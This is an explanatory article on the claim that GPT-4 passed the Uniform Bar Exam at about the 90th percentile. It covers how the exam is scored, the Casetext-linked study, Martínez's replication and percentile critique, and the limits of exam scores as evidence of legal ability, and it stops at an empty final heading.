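# Marketing claims that language models pass professional exams, and how reliable the results are

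## How professional exams are scored and why companies quote the scores

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, scoring "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer almost any question in writing. The bar exam is the test that most American law graduates must pass before a state will license them as lawyers. It was simulated in that researchers, not a state, gave the model the questions. The abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the result, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, called it perhaps the most widely publicized of the model's abilities. Companies have since advertised other models, and products for lawyers and doctors, with similar exam scores.

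OpenAI probably picked the bar exam result because nearly everyone has a rough idea of what a bar exam is and who passes it. The table of exam results in its report has 34 rows, and some of the results are poor. GPT-4 scored below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and between the 8th and 22nd on the English literature exam that American high-school students take for college credit. Few people know what a Codeforces rating means. As *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out, people take professional exams in a particular context, such as the end of medical school. A person who passes has therefore usually had years of training, which a model doesn't need to produce the answers.

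Two employees of Casetext, the legal-software company whose product CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, co-wrote the bar exam study. Casetext's promotion tied the 90th-percentile score to the product and listed the media coverage, from The Wall Street Journal to The Late Show with Stephen Colbert. The trade site LawNext (2023) quoted Casetext's claim in a press release that the implications "go far beyond passing the bar exam". Illinois Tech, which employed another co-author, went further in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), presenting the pass as proof that a program can do complex legal tasks as well as humans or better. OpenAI was more careful, and described GPT-4 as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios in the same sentence that announced the score.

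### The Uniform Bar Exam

The bar exam GPT-4 took was the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes for states that choose to use it. According to NCBE's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, candidates first sat it in February 2011, and by 2023, 41 jurisdictions used it (mostly states, plus the District of Columbia and the Virgin Islands). Candidates can use a score earned in one jurisdiction to apply in another. The exam has three parts and a maximum score of 400 points.

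| Part | What the candidate does | Time | Points | Who grades it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | NCBE |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | Six essays | 3 hours | 120 | The state |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | Two practical drafting tasks | 3 hours | 80 | The state |

The MPT is the part of the exam most like a lawyer's daily work. The candidate uses only the documents and legal materials in the test packet to write something like a memo. The Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)* describes the tasks as ones a beginning lawyer should be able to accomplish. The board's graders mark each task from 0 to 6. Half of the exam's 400 points therefore depend on graders' judgment of written answers.

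The points are scaled scores, which are raw scores (the number of questions a candidate got right) converted to make different sittings comparable. NCBE calls this equating. If the July questions are harder than the February ones, a candidate needs fewer right answers in July to reach, say, 140 on the MBE, so a 140 represents the same level of knowledge both times. NCBE cannot say in advance how many right answers a given scaled score will require. It also converts the written marks to the MBE's scale before adding the scores together. Models are tested outside official sittings, so their testers have to estimate these conversions.

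Each jurisdiction that uses the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) sets its own pass mark. In 2023 the marks ranged from 260, in Alabama and Minnesota among others, to 272 in Pennsylvania. The most common was 270, used in 19 of the 41 jurisdictions. New York, which accounted for almost a third of that year's UBE scores, required 266. The 298 that OpenAI reported would therefore have passed in every jurisdiction by at least 26 points, regardless of how it ranked against other test-takers' scores.

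Scores are ranked by percentile, the share of a stated group of test takers who scored lower, so the same score can have a different percentile in a different group. By NCBE's 2023 figures, a candidate with 270 points did better than about 62% of February candidates and about 34% of July candidates. The February candidates were weaker on the whole, with a mean score of 260.9 against 281.8 in July. Whether GPT-4 belonged in the top 10% also depends on which group it is compared with.

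NCBE has since begun to replace the exam. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the first NextGen version in July 2026, in places including Maryland, Missouri and Oregon. NCBE (2026) explained in September that they receive one overall score between 500 and 750, with no separate section scores. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists pass marks between 610 and 616 and warns against comparing scores across the two exams. The older exam continues elsewhere until February 2028. A company that quotes "a bar exam score" now has to specify which exam it means, and GPT-4's 298 has no equivalent on the new scale.

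### The LSAT

OpenAI also reported a score of 163 on the LSAT, at about the 88th percentile. The LSAT is an admission test for law school. It requires no knowledge of law and does not license anyone to practice. According to *LSAT Scoring*, from the Law School Admission Council, which runs the test, the score depends only on the number of correct answers, with no deduction for wrong ones. The council converts that number to a scale from 120 to 180 and sends the result to the law schools the candidate has applied to, which decide how much weight to give it. The test has no pass mark, as *LSAT Scores*, from the test-preparation company Blueprint Prep, states, so a headline saying that a model "passed the LSAT" is meaningless.

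The LSAT has no passing score, so the percentile conveys most of what a result means, and the percentile for a given score changes over time. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) calculates it from the previous three testing years. In LSAC's *LSAT Percentile Table* for 2023 to 2026, a score of 163 is at the 80th percentile, eight points lower than the figure OpenAI gave in 2023 for the same score. According to College Raptor's *What Is A Good LSAT Score Range For Law School?*, the test also dropped its logic games section in August 2024, leaving logical reasoning and reading comprehension as the scored sections.

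LawHub's *How Is the LSAT Scored?* tells candidates that law schools receive every score with a band around it, because the same person might do slightly better or worse on another day through luck or illness. The band's width comes from the standard error of measurement, an estimate of how far a reported score tends to lie from the candidate's true level. OpenAI's table gives GPT-4's exam scores without such a band.

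### Contamination, validity and reliability

Some problems with exam scores are unique to models, or at least much worse for them. One is contamination, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, defines as the presence of test examples or close variants of them in the training data. If a tutoring website posts an old LSAT question with its answer, and a company later trains a model on that website, the model could answer the question correctly from memory. Human candidates also practice on old exams, but on exam day they face questions they have not seen, whereas a model tested on published exams may face questions that were in its training data.

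Checking for contamination is hard. Methods that look for word-for-word overlap are less reliable when a question has been paraphrased, and *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reading "no contamination detected" as a statement about the method used and the data available to it. That result does not prove that the training data were clean. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data, and reported how it had dealt with them.

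*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a test score supports claims about the thing the test is supposed to measure. It gives the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so although the test may suit human candidates, a model's results would not predict how the model handles large numbers, where language models struggle.

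Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn this worry into a general objection to giving AI systems human tests. Test makers select and calibrate their questions on a particular human population, and outside that population the score may not mean the same thing. The formal condition is measurement invariance. Write X for the test result, ξ for the underlying ability and g for the group a test taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

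F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of results. In words, test takers with the same ability y should have the same chances of each result, whichever group they come from. If a model can recall answers that a person of equal legal ability would have to work out, the condition fails, and the model's score flatters it by comparison.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that treating a model's score as a measurement of a human trait is an error unless someone has shown that the test works the same way for models. That seems right for personality or general intelligence, but the objection matters less for claims about legal software. A law firm does not need to know whether GPT-4 has legal ability in the human sense if models with higher exam scores also write better memos. Whether they do must be tested empirically.

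A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that such output is plausible as well as wrong. The standard legal example is a citation to a court decision that does not exist. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI tool had generated. Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to detecting hallucinations because the candidate only picks from answers that somebody else wrote, and all wrong choices are scored the same.

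Reliability is how dependably a result or a system holds up across repeated tries, reworded questions, different graders and real use. A model that reads a contract clause correctly on one try and misreads it on the next is unreliable even if its average is high. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency across identical runs, robustness when conditions change, and predictability, which includes whether a system can recognize when it is likely to fail. According to the paper, more capable systems are not automatically more reliable, so evaluators have to measure capability and reliability separately. Ordinary exams are little help in measuring reliability. Bean and colleagues observe that human exams seldom repeat a question in several phrasings, whereas language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording.

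### From "it passed the bar" to "it can do the work"

A reader who hears that a model passed the bar near the top of the field, and concludes that it can do a lawyer's work, has accepted four things along the way:

1. The score is correct. The testers used suitable questions, graded the answers as real examiners would, and converted the marks properly.
2. The comparison group is fair. The people the model outscored are the people the reader has in mind, who may be practicing lawyers or may be everyone who turned up.
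3. The questions were new to the model.
4. The exam predicts work. Whoever does well on it, human or model, also does well at the tasks a client pays for.

The cases from law and medicine test these steps, and different claims depend on different ones. A claim that a model passed does not depend on the second step, because a pass mark is a fixed number, but a "top 10%" claim depends on it entirely. An error in the first step could make a score too high or too low. Bean and colleagues note that strict answer formats can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, which would make its score too low.

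The fourth step, from exam score to performance at work, is the one that matters to a buyer, and it is open to doubt even for people. Martínez points out that the UBE covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and that practicing lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. States can accept these limits because the exam is a minimum requirement and most candidates have a law degree. The step is weaker still for a model, whose abilities may be uneven. Other language-model benchmarks provide little evidence that test scores carry over to work, since fewer than 10% of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

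People generalize from one task to another because this works tolerably well when they judge other people. Someone who can write a sound essay on contract law, for example, can probably summarize a contract. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives a formal account of how users judge a model this way. They see its answer to one question and revise their belief about whether it will get another right. With models, this guess can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, one model is better than another on every question, yet it makes more errors in use because its successes lead people to rely on it for the questions it gets wrong.

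## GPT-4's reported score of 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam

Four researchers from outside OpenAI, including the two from Casetext, gave GPT-4 the bar exam. The multiple-choice half of the score is more reliable than the written half, because it was graded against an answer key and another researcher later reproduced it almost exactly. For the written half, two of the four researchers graded GPT-4's answers using their own judgment.

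### GPT-3.5's failed attempt

In December 2022, Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Illinois Tech, tested GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on the exam's multiple-choice half (the MBE). *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the questions right on an NCBE practice exam, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The human average was 68%, and they put the passing level at roughly 60%. GPT-3.5 therefore failed, although it reached a passing rate in two of the seven subjects, evidence and torts.

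The 50.3% was the best result of many attempts. Bommarito and Katz ran 107 sample exams, varying the prompt (the wording of the request) and settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output. They tried seven styles of prompt, some asking for a single letter and some for an explanation as well. Asking the model to rank its top three answers worked best, but they could not explain why. They also trained six versions of the model on 200 extra practice questions, and all six did worse than the original. Katz and Bommarito later pointed out that the averages in their tables were between 42% and 46%, below the headline 50.3%. Reporting the best of many results tends to overstate a model's ability, since some combination of settings will come out ahead partly by luck.

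Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model might pass the bar exam within 0 to 18 months, based partly on anecdotes about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. GPT-4 passed less than three months later.

### How GPT-4 took the exam

Katz and Bommarito wrote *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024) with Pablo Arredondo, Casetext's co-founder and chief innovation officer, and Shang Gao, also of Casetext. They worked directly with OpenAI, used an early version of the model, and this time tested all three parts of the exam. They posted a draft on March 15, 2023, the day after GPT-4's launch, and a Royal Society journal published the final version a year later.

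The multiple-choice questions came from a full-length practice exam that NCBE had assembled from official questions used in past sittings. The essays and drafting tasks came from the July 2022 bar exam, the most recent that examiners had released. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the questions and reported finding none of them.

A program sent the MBE questions to GPT-4 and marked its answers automatically. Both prompts told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices, and one also asked it to justify its answer and cite legal authority. Neither included worked examples (a zero-shot test). Martínez, who examined the study's data, counts three runs at each of three temperature settings for each prompt, for a total of 18 complete exams.

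GPT-4 answered an average of 75.7% of the questions correctly across all runs. Because it is an average, this figure is fairer than the earlier study's 50.3%. On the same questions, a test version of ChatGPT that OpenAI supplied got 49.2%, and GPT-3.5 got 45.1%.

GPT-4's accuracy varied considerably by subject. It answered 88.1% of contracts questions correctly but only 61.1% of those in civil procedure, the rules for running a lawsuit, which is also the hardest subject for people. It beat the average human candidate in five of the seven subjects and fell short in constitutional law and torts, the area of law that covers injury claims. On roughly 15% of the torts questions, it ranked the correct answer last of the four choices.

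Each bar exam essay question describes a situation and then asks three or four things about it. Katz and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote more detailed answers when given one of these sub-questions at a time, so they split the questions up and lightly reworded each part into a complete sentence. They split the drafting tasks in the same way. They called this a small modification, which may be true for the essays. It seems to matter more for the drafting tasks, where a human candidate has to plan one document that covers everything the supervising lawyer asked for, while GPT-4 answered the first task in four separate pieces.

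Katz and colleagues had expected the drafting tasks to be the harder of the two, because the statutes and cases in the packet may contradict real law, and a model trained on real law might easily cite that instead. GPT-4 mostly avoided this mistake. In a family-law task about an annulment, it correctly identified which state's law applied and recognized that the court could end the marriage but could not divide property in another state. ChatGPT got both points wrong.

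Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, agreed on a mark out of 6 for each answer. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 over the six essays, with marks ranging from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence, and got 4.2 and 4.1 on the two drafting tasks. The paper discloses that GPT-4 miscalculated who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, gave a wrong answer about a federal court's jurisdiction after a new party had joined the case, and mishandled the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law. It also notes that most people who pass the bar exam make errors in their essays.

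### Adding up the score

GPT-4's accuracy of 75.7% on 200 questions is about 151 right answers, which must be converted to the exam's own scale. Martínez multiplies the number of right answers by 190/200 and looks up the result on a conversion chart based on NCBE data. For GPT-4 the result is about 144, which the chart converts to a scaled score of 158. Katz and colleagues arrived at 157.

For the written parts, simple proportion reproduces the points in their article.

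| Part | GPT-4's result | Conversion | GPT-4's points | ChatGPT's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBE | 75.7% correct | Raw score to scaled score | 157 | 116 |
| Six essays | 4.2 out of 6 | 4.2 ÷ 6 × 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Two drafting tasks | 4.2 out of 6 | 4.2 ÷ 6 × 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | | | 297 | 213 |

OpenAI reported a score of 298. Martínez breaks this down into 158 for the multiple-choice half (the MBE) and 140 for the written half, so the one-point difference from the article's score comes from the MBE.

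Bar examiners scale written marks so that their average and spread match those of the candidates' MBE scores, rather than converting them by simple proportion. The value of a 4.2 therefore depends on how the other candidates did, and GPT-4's answers were not graded alongside theirs. Simple proportion does give sensible results near the pass mark. Most jurisdictions treat a 4 as a passing essay, and four-sixths of 200 is about 133, half of the 266 that New York requires. Still, OpenAI's figure is much less precise than it looks, because a one-mark change on every written answer moves the total by 33 points. If the two graders were half a mark too generous or too strict throughout, the total would be off by about 17 points.

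### What OpenAI and Casetext told the public

In its technical report, OpenAI thanks "our collaborators at Casetext and Stanford CodeX" and names all four people who ran the test. CodeX is Stanford's center for legal informatics. Arredondo was both a fellow there and a Casetext executive, so the Stanford credit did not make the study independent of Casetext.

Casetext launched CoCounsel on March 1, 2023, and revealed two weeks later, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, that the product ran on the new model. According to National Magazine's *Law’s AI revolution is here*, Casetext had been building it on GPT-4 for months under an exclusive deal with OpenAI. Both companies therefore stood to gain from a high score. Neither concealed the connection, and Casetext advertised that its own staff had co-written the study. This financial interest is a reason to check the marking carefully, particularly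 where it required judgment, but it does not show that anything was wrong.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, used the bar exam as its example of "human-level performance" and contrasted GPT-4's score in the top 10% with GPT-3.5's score around the bottom 10%. Whether 298 points put GPT-4 in the top 10% is a separate question from whether it scored 298. Further down, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable" because it invents facts and makes reasoning errors, and that it could be confidently wrong and fail to double-check its work. OpenAI advised great care in high-stakes uses, such as having a person review the output, and in some cases avoiding those uses.

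These warnings are serious, and a lawyer who read the whole page would have had little excuse for filing GPT-4's work unchecked. But they concern the model in general, and OpenAI attached no such warning to the exam score. Its technical report also describes the exam more favorably than the study supports. Under the table of exam results, OpenAI wrote that it had simulated the conditions and scoring of the real exam in each case, with grading by exam-specific rubrics. This is hard to reconcile with how Katz and colleagues handled the bar exam essays, because they split up the questions and marked the answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. OpenAI hired contractors with relevant grading experience for the English and history essays that it tested itself, but not for the bar exam, its most famous result.

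Casetext was less cautious in its marketing. LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) quoted Arredondo as saying that GPT-4 "heralds nothing short of a new age in the practice of law". According to LawNext's *Casetext’s Three Top Execs On CoCounsel*, the company called CoCounsel the world's first reliable AI legal assistant. Fisher Phillips, a law firm and Casetext customer, wrote in the headline of *Casetext’s CoCounsel is Powered by OpenAI’s GPT-4* (2023) that the tool "proves reliability by passing the Uniform Bar Exam".

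GPT-4's score did not prove that CoCounsel was reliable. The researchers had tested GPT-4, and CoCounsel was a separate product whose added software could have made it better or worse than GPT-4 alone. A high average score also doesn't show reliability, and GPT-4 got about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong. Arredondo seems to have understood the difference. In a 2023 interview with Stanford Law School, he said GPT-4 alone was not sufficient for lawyers' professional use, which is also an argument for buying a product like CoCounsel.

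Katz valued the result because it made the technology's progress concrete for people. "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se," he told Wilkins in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*. Katz and colleagues end the journal article by stating that the long-awaited "legal force multiplier" had arrived, but they also warn that GPT-4 could invent sources and misread facts, and say that a person should stay involved in its use.

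Some readers will also have misunderstood which program passed. National Magazine credited the pass to ChatGPT, although the same article explained that the free version still ran on GPT-3.5 and that only paying users could get GPT-4. Anyone who heard that "ChatGPT passed the bar" and asked the free version a legal question was therefore using GPT-3.5, which scored 213 in OpenAI's own table, a failing score in every jurisdiction.

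### Rerunning the multiple-choice half

Martínez posted the first version of a critique in May 2023, less than two months after the launch, and declared no financial interest in the matter. Part of the critique was a replication of the test by Katz and colleagues. Martínez bought official MBE questions from an authorized reseller, used the same two prompts, and added two temperature settings to the original three. Martínez ran each combination five times, for a total of 50 complete exams, compared with 18 in the original test.

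GPT-4 got 75.6% right in the replication, compared with 75.7% originally, and a statistical comparison of the two sets of runs found no significant difference. Neither temperature nor the choice between the two prompts made a significant difference, and the averages for the ten combinations all fell between 75.0% and 76.6%. This close replication answers any suspicion that Casetext's involvement had inflated this half of the score.

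The two original prompts were fairly similar, so Martínez also compared two that differed more. In one condition, the prompt was only "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and its four options. In the other, GPT-4 got the best settings from the replication and several example questions, each with a sample answer and explanation. Martínez ran each condition five times.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Scaled MBE score |
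| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal instruction | 70.9% | about 150 |
| The study's own prompts, as Martínez reran them | 75.6% | 158 |
| Tailored, with worked examples | 79.5% | about 164 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about 17 questions out of 200. It is statistically significant and comes entirely from how the tester prompted the model. GPT-4 therefore had a range of MBE scores in 2023, depending on how much effort went into the prompt. A busy lawyer typing a question into a chat window probably got results closer to the bottom of that range.

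These results reflect fairly well on Katz and colleagues, who had written that better prompting would almost certainly raise the score, as it did. Their published figure is near the middle of Martínez's range, so they had not sought the most flattering set-up. If the score on the written half is held at 140, the total would range from about 290 to 304, and GPT-4 would pass comfortably at either end.

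### The dispute over the essay marks

The written half is much harder to check because it has no answer key. Martínez objects that the marking departed from the official procedure in three ways, so nobody can be confident that a real examiner would have given the same marks.

The graders had no official rubric. NCBE gives bar examiners detailed guidelines for each essay and a point sheet listing the issues it raises and the analysis it calls for. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland had published from real candidates. Maryland's examiners describe these as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, and do not say what marks they received. An answer that looks about as good as one of these is probably a pass, but it is not clear whether it deserves a 4 or a 5.

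They also had no training as bar examiners. Martínez accepts that they were experts in legal reasoning, but official graders go through standardized training in how to apply the scale, and a person can know the law well without knowing how to tell a 3 from a 4.

The marking of GPT-4's essays was not fully blind, and the graders did not calibrate their marks in the official way. In a real sitting, graders first rank 30 sample essays of varying quality without knowing who wrote them, then assign marks and compare results until a 5 from one grader means the same as a 5 from another. The researchers knew from the start that they were reading GPT-4's work. They later sent selected samples to outside lawyers, and Martínez describes these samples as blinded, but the lawyers apparently had no rubric or calibration set either.

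Katz and colleagues conceded that they could not replicate NCBE's process. They said in their defense that they debated each mark and deliberately graded conservatively, and that the outside reviewers' marks were equal to theirs or higher. They also put all of GPT-4's answers online, with the marks for every essay sub-question, and invited readers to judge for themselves. Martínez called the draft "very well-documented and transparent" about how it computed the scores. The journal version of April 2024 lists Martínez's critique among its references and keeps the total of 297.

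The defense is reasonable but limited. Selected samples are weaker evidence than random ones, and graders who know they are marking a remarkable new machine's answers may be unintentionally generous. But none of the three faults shows that the marks were too high. Without a rubric, the graders could just as well have overlooked points that an examiner would have credited.

Martínez offers one argument that GPT-4's essay scores were too high. On the other writing tests in OpenAI's report, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. Both models got 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, and both did poorly on the two English exams, which makes a jump from 3.0 to 4.2 on bar essays look suspicious. But the English exams reward good prose, whereas a bar essay mostly rewards finding the right legal rule and applying it to the facts. GPT-4 had gained more than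 26 percentage points over ChatGPT on multiple-choice questions about the same body of law, so one would expect its essays to improve too. In the published answers to the evidence essay, for example, GPT-4 discussed all four conditions that the federal rules set for expert testimony, while ChatGPT left one out.

With 158 points from the MBE, GPT-4 needed 112 from the written half to reach the usual pass mark of 270. By the same simple proportion, that is an average of just under 3.4 out of 6. For GPT-4 to have failed, the graders would have had to be too generous by more than 0.8 of a mark on average across all eight answers. Martínez grants that the essay scores would need to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the claim that GPT-4 passed.

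GPT-4's passing result seems right, but it depends on the essays having been clearly better than ChatGPT's, whose written answers earned 97 points. With that written score, GPT-4 would have totaled about 255 and failed everywhere despite its strong multiple-choice score. The published answers support the claim that GPT-4's essays were clearly better, but there is much weaker support for an exact written score of 140. Trained bar graders could still settle the score by marking GPT-4's July 2022 answers blind, mixed in with those of real candidates from the same sitting.

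## Whether 298 put GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers

A score of 298 beats about 90% of the people who take the bar exam in February, most of whom have failed it before. It beats about 68% of July candidates, and only about half of the people who pass. OpenAI reported the 90% figure without saying which test takers it meant.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI explained in an appendix how it had calculated the percentiles for most of the exams in its report. For the rest it cited official score distributions, but Martínez checked those references and found nothing about the Uniform Bar Exam. OpenAI had no official distribution to cite because NCBE did not publish percentiles for the exam when GPT-4 came out. States mostly announced only pass rates, since a candidate's rank doesn't affect licensing. The percentile presumably came from the researchers who had given GPT-4 the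 exam.

The likely source of the claim is a footnote in the draft that Katz and colleagues posted in March 2023. To explain what a score of 297 meant, they wrote that on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" ChatGPT would be below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 would be "approaching the 90th percentile". They did not name the state or the date. OpenAI rounded this to "~90th" in its table and "around the top 10%" in its abstract. A score approaching the 90th percentile is just outside the top 10%, but this rounding matters far less than the choice of chart.

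According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers' benchmark was the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Illinois used to publish percentile charts for its own exam, which was similar enough to the UBE that candidates elsewhere used the charts to estimate their rank. On the February 2019 chart, 290 points is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th, so 298 would be at about the 89th, which fits the footnote well.

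The choice of the February 2019 chart may have been innocent. Illinois stopped publishing the charts when it adopted the UBE in July 2019, so the February 2019 chart was the last, and OpenAI's general policy was to use the most recent distribution available for each exam. But Illinois had also published a chart for July 2018, which puts 298 at about the 68th percentile.

### Why February candidates score lower

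Most people who take the bar exam in July are taking it for the first time. Many who fail try again in February, so a much larger share of the February group has already failed at least once. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were first-timers.

Repeaters do much worse than first-time takers. Martínez cites figures from Illinois, where 62% of first-time takers and 35% of repeaters passed in February 2023. The overall pass rate was 43%, compared with 68% for a July exam. The percentile charts also show a gap between February and July, with a median score of about 264 in February 2019 and about 282 in July 2018.

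Even the July group includes repeaters, who make up an estimated 23% of July candidates nationally and score 16 points lower than first-timers on the MBE. Martínez therefore argues for comparing GPT-4 with first-timers only, because otherwise a person who fails twice and then passes counts as three test takers, two with failing scores.

### Martínez's estimates

Martínez took the 298 as given and estimated percentiles for the whole exam and for each half.

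| Comparison group | Whole exam | MBE | Written half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates (Illinois, 2019) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois, 2018) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 ranked much higher on multiple choice than on writing against every group of test takers. On the MBE, the multiple-choice half, it scored in the top 10% of February candidates but not of any other group. On the written half, it scored slightly below the middle of the July group.

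GPT-3.5 also ranks lower by this method. OpenAI put it at about the 10th percentile, while Martínez puts it at about the 2nd among first-time test takers. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is therefore about 60 percentile points instead of 80, which Martínez still calls impressive.

### The calculation

The July percentiles come directly from the Illinois chart. No such chart exists for first-timers, so Martínez estimated how their scores are distributed, starting with the average. According to NCBE, first-timers average 143.8 on the MBE. Because examiners scale the written half to match the MBE, Martínez doubled this average to get 287.6 for the whole exam.

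The next step was to find the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically spread around the average. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and worked backwards from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, using

σ = (x − μ) / z,

where σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the pass mark. The failure rate determines z. Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. With New York's pass mark of 266, that corresponds to about 27% of first-timers failing, since 27% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.61 standard deviations below the average, and (266 − 287.6) / −0.61 is about 35.

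GPT-4's position follows from the same formula:

z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30.

About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. By the same method, that is 31% of first-timers. So out of every 100 first-timers, 69 passed and 62 scored below GPT-4. Of those 62, 31 failed and 31 passed, so GPT-4 outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

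Martínez's abstract gives this last figure as about the 48th percentile, but the results section and its table give the 45th, which the calculation supports. The 48 may be the percentile for a round score of 300, as listed in another of the paper's tables, or it may be left over from an earlier version that estimated the standard deviation differently. Most press coverage used the abstract's number.

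### How much the assumptions matter

Assuming a normal distribution is fairly safe. Published charts of MBE scores look roughly normal, and 298 is close to the average, where the exact shape of the curve makes little difference. The July estimate of the 68th percentile doesn't depend on this assumption.

The standard deviation is more doubtful. Martínez combined a national average with a pass rate from New York, whose candidates may be stronger or weaker than the national average. The result also looks too large. Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 17.5 points for each half of the exam, so the total would have a standard deviation of 35 only if every candidate did equally well on both halves. Candidates are often better at one half than the other, which makes total scores vary less.

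NCBE's figures for 2023, which were not available when GPT-4 launched, allow a rough check. In July, the average score was 281.8 and 34% of candidates scored below 270. If scores were normally distributed, the standard deviation was about 29 and 298 was at about the 71st percentile. The same calculation for February 2023 puts 298 at about the 89th percentile. So the old Illinois charts seem to have been a decent guide to national results, and each side of the dispute has the right percentile for the group it chose.

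Using a standard deviation of 29 for first-timers moves GPT-4 only from the 62nd to the 64th percentile of that group. Among those who passed, it rises from the 45th to about the 50th, so it looks like a typical successful candidate instead of a slightly below-average one, but it is still far below the top 10%. To reach the top 10%, GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points on the July 2018 chart, or about 332 among first-timers by Martínez's method. With 158 points from the MBE, it would have had to average roughly 5 out of 6 on its written answers instead of 4.2.

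Martínez's estimates for the written half are much less reliable. The examiners never scaled GPT-4's 140 points, so comparing them with properly scaled scores is questionable, and the grading also had faults.

Martínez's figure of the 15th percentile among people who passed leaves out everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270, as if all of them had failed. But some of them passed because they did well on multiple choice, and GPT-4's written score of 140 is higher than all of theirs. Martínez acknowledges that the assumption is implausible but argues that errors in the two halves should offset each other. Offsetting errors would not correct the figure for the written half alone. If the correlation between the halves is 0.65, for example, GPT-4's written score is at about the 20th percentile of those who passed, not the 15th.

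A small grading error would matter more than any of this. Martínez considers what would happen if GPT-4's true written score were 9 points lower, at 131. GPT-4 would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates, from the 42nd to the 24th of first-timers, and below the 5th of those who passed. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark on each answer, and two expert graders could easily differ by that much. The error could equally have gone the other way, and if GPT-4 deserved 149, it would be at about the 62nd percentile of first-timers on the written half.

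The whole-exam percentile changes less, from about the 52nd among first-timers if the score is 9 points lower to about the 71st if it is 9 points higher. It is therefore fair to describe GPT-4's overall result as somewhat above the average first-timer's. The evidence is too weak to support a claim as specific as "15th percentile on essays", which deserves as much skepticism as OpenAI's "top 10%".

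### The original researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the critique, telling Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Law students may have learned less during the pandemic, so GPT-4 might rank higher against more recent candidates.

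It isn't clear what they meant about the essays. The total of 297 includes 140 points for written work, and leaving out the written half would have raised GPT-4's percentile, since its multiple-choice score ranked higher. They may have meant that they ignored the higher marks some outside reviewers gave. If so, that supports the score of 297 but doesn't affect which candidates to compare it with.

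The pandemic argument is reasonable in principle, but the effect seems small. GPT-4 scored at about the 71st percentile of July candidates on the 2023 figures, compared with the 68th on the 2018 chart. Neither argument answers Martínez's main objection, that February candidates are an unusually weak group.

The researchers did agree with Martínez that it was difficult to convert scores to percentiles without published score distributions. They also complained, fairly, about the attention the percentile received, since their draft was about the score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. They said they would use the final version to "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding". The main text of the 2024 journal article again reports that GPT-4 passed with a score of 297, and does not rank it among all candidates.

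### Which comparison group to use

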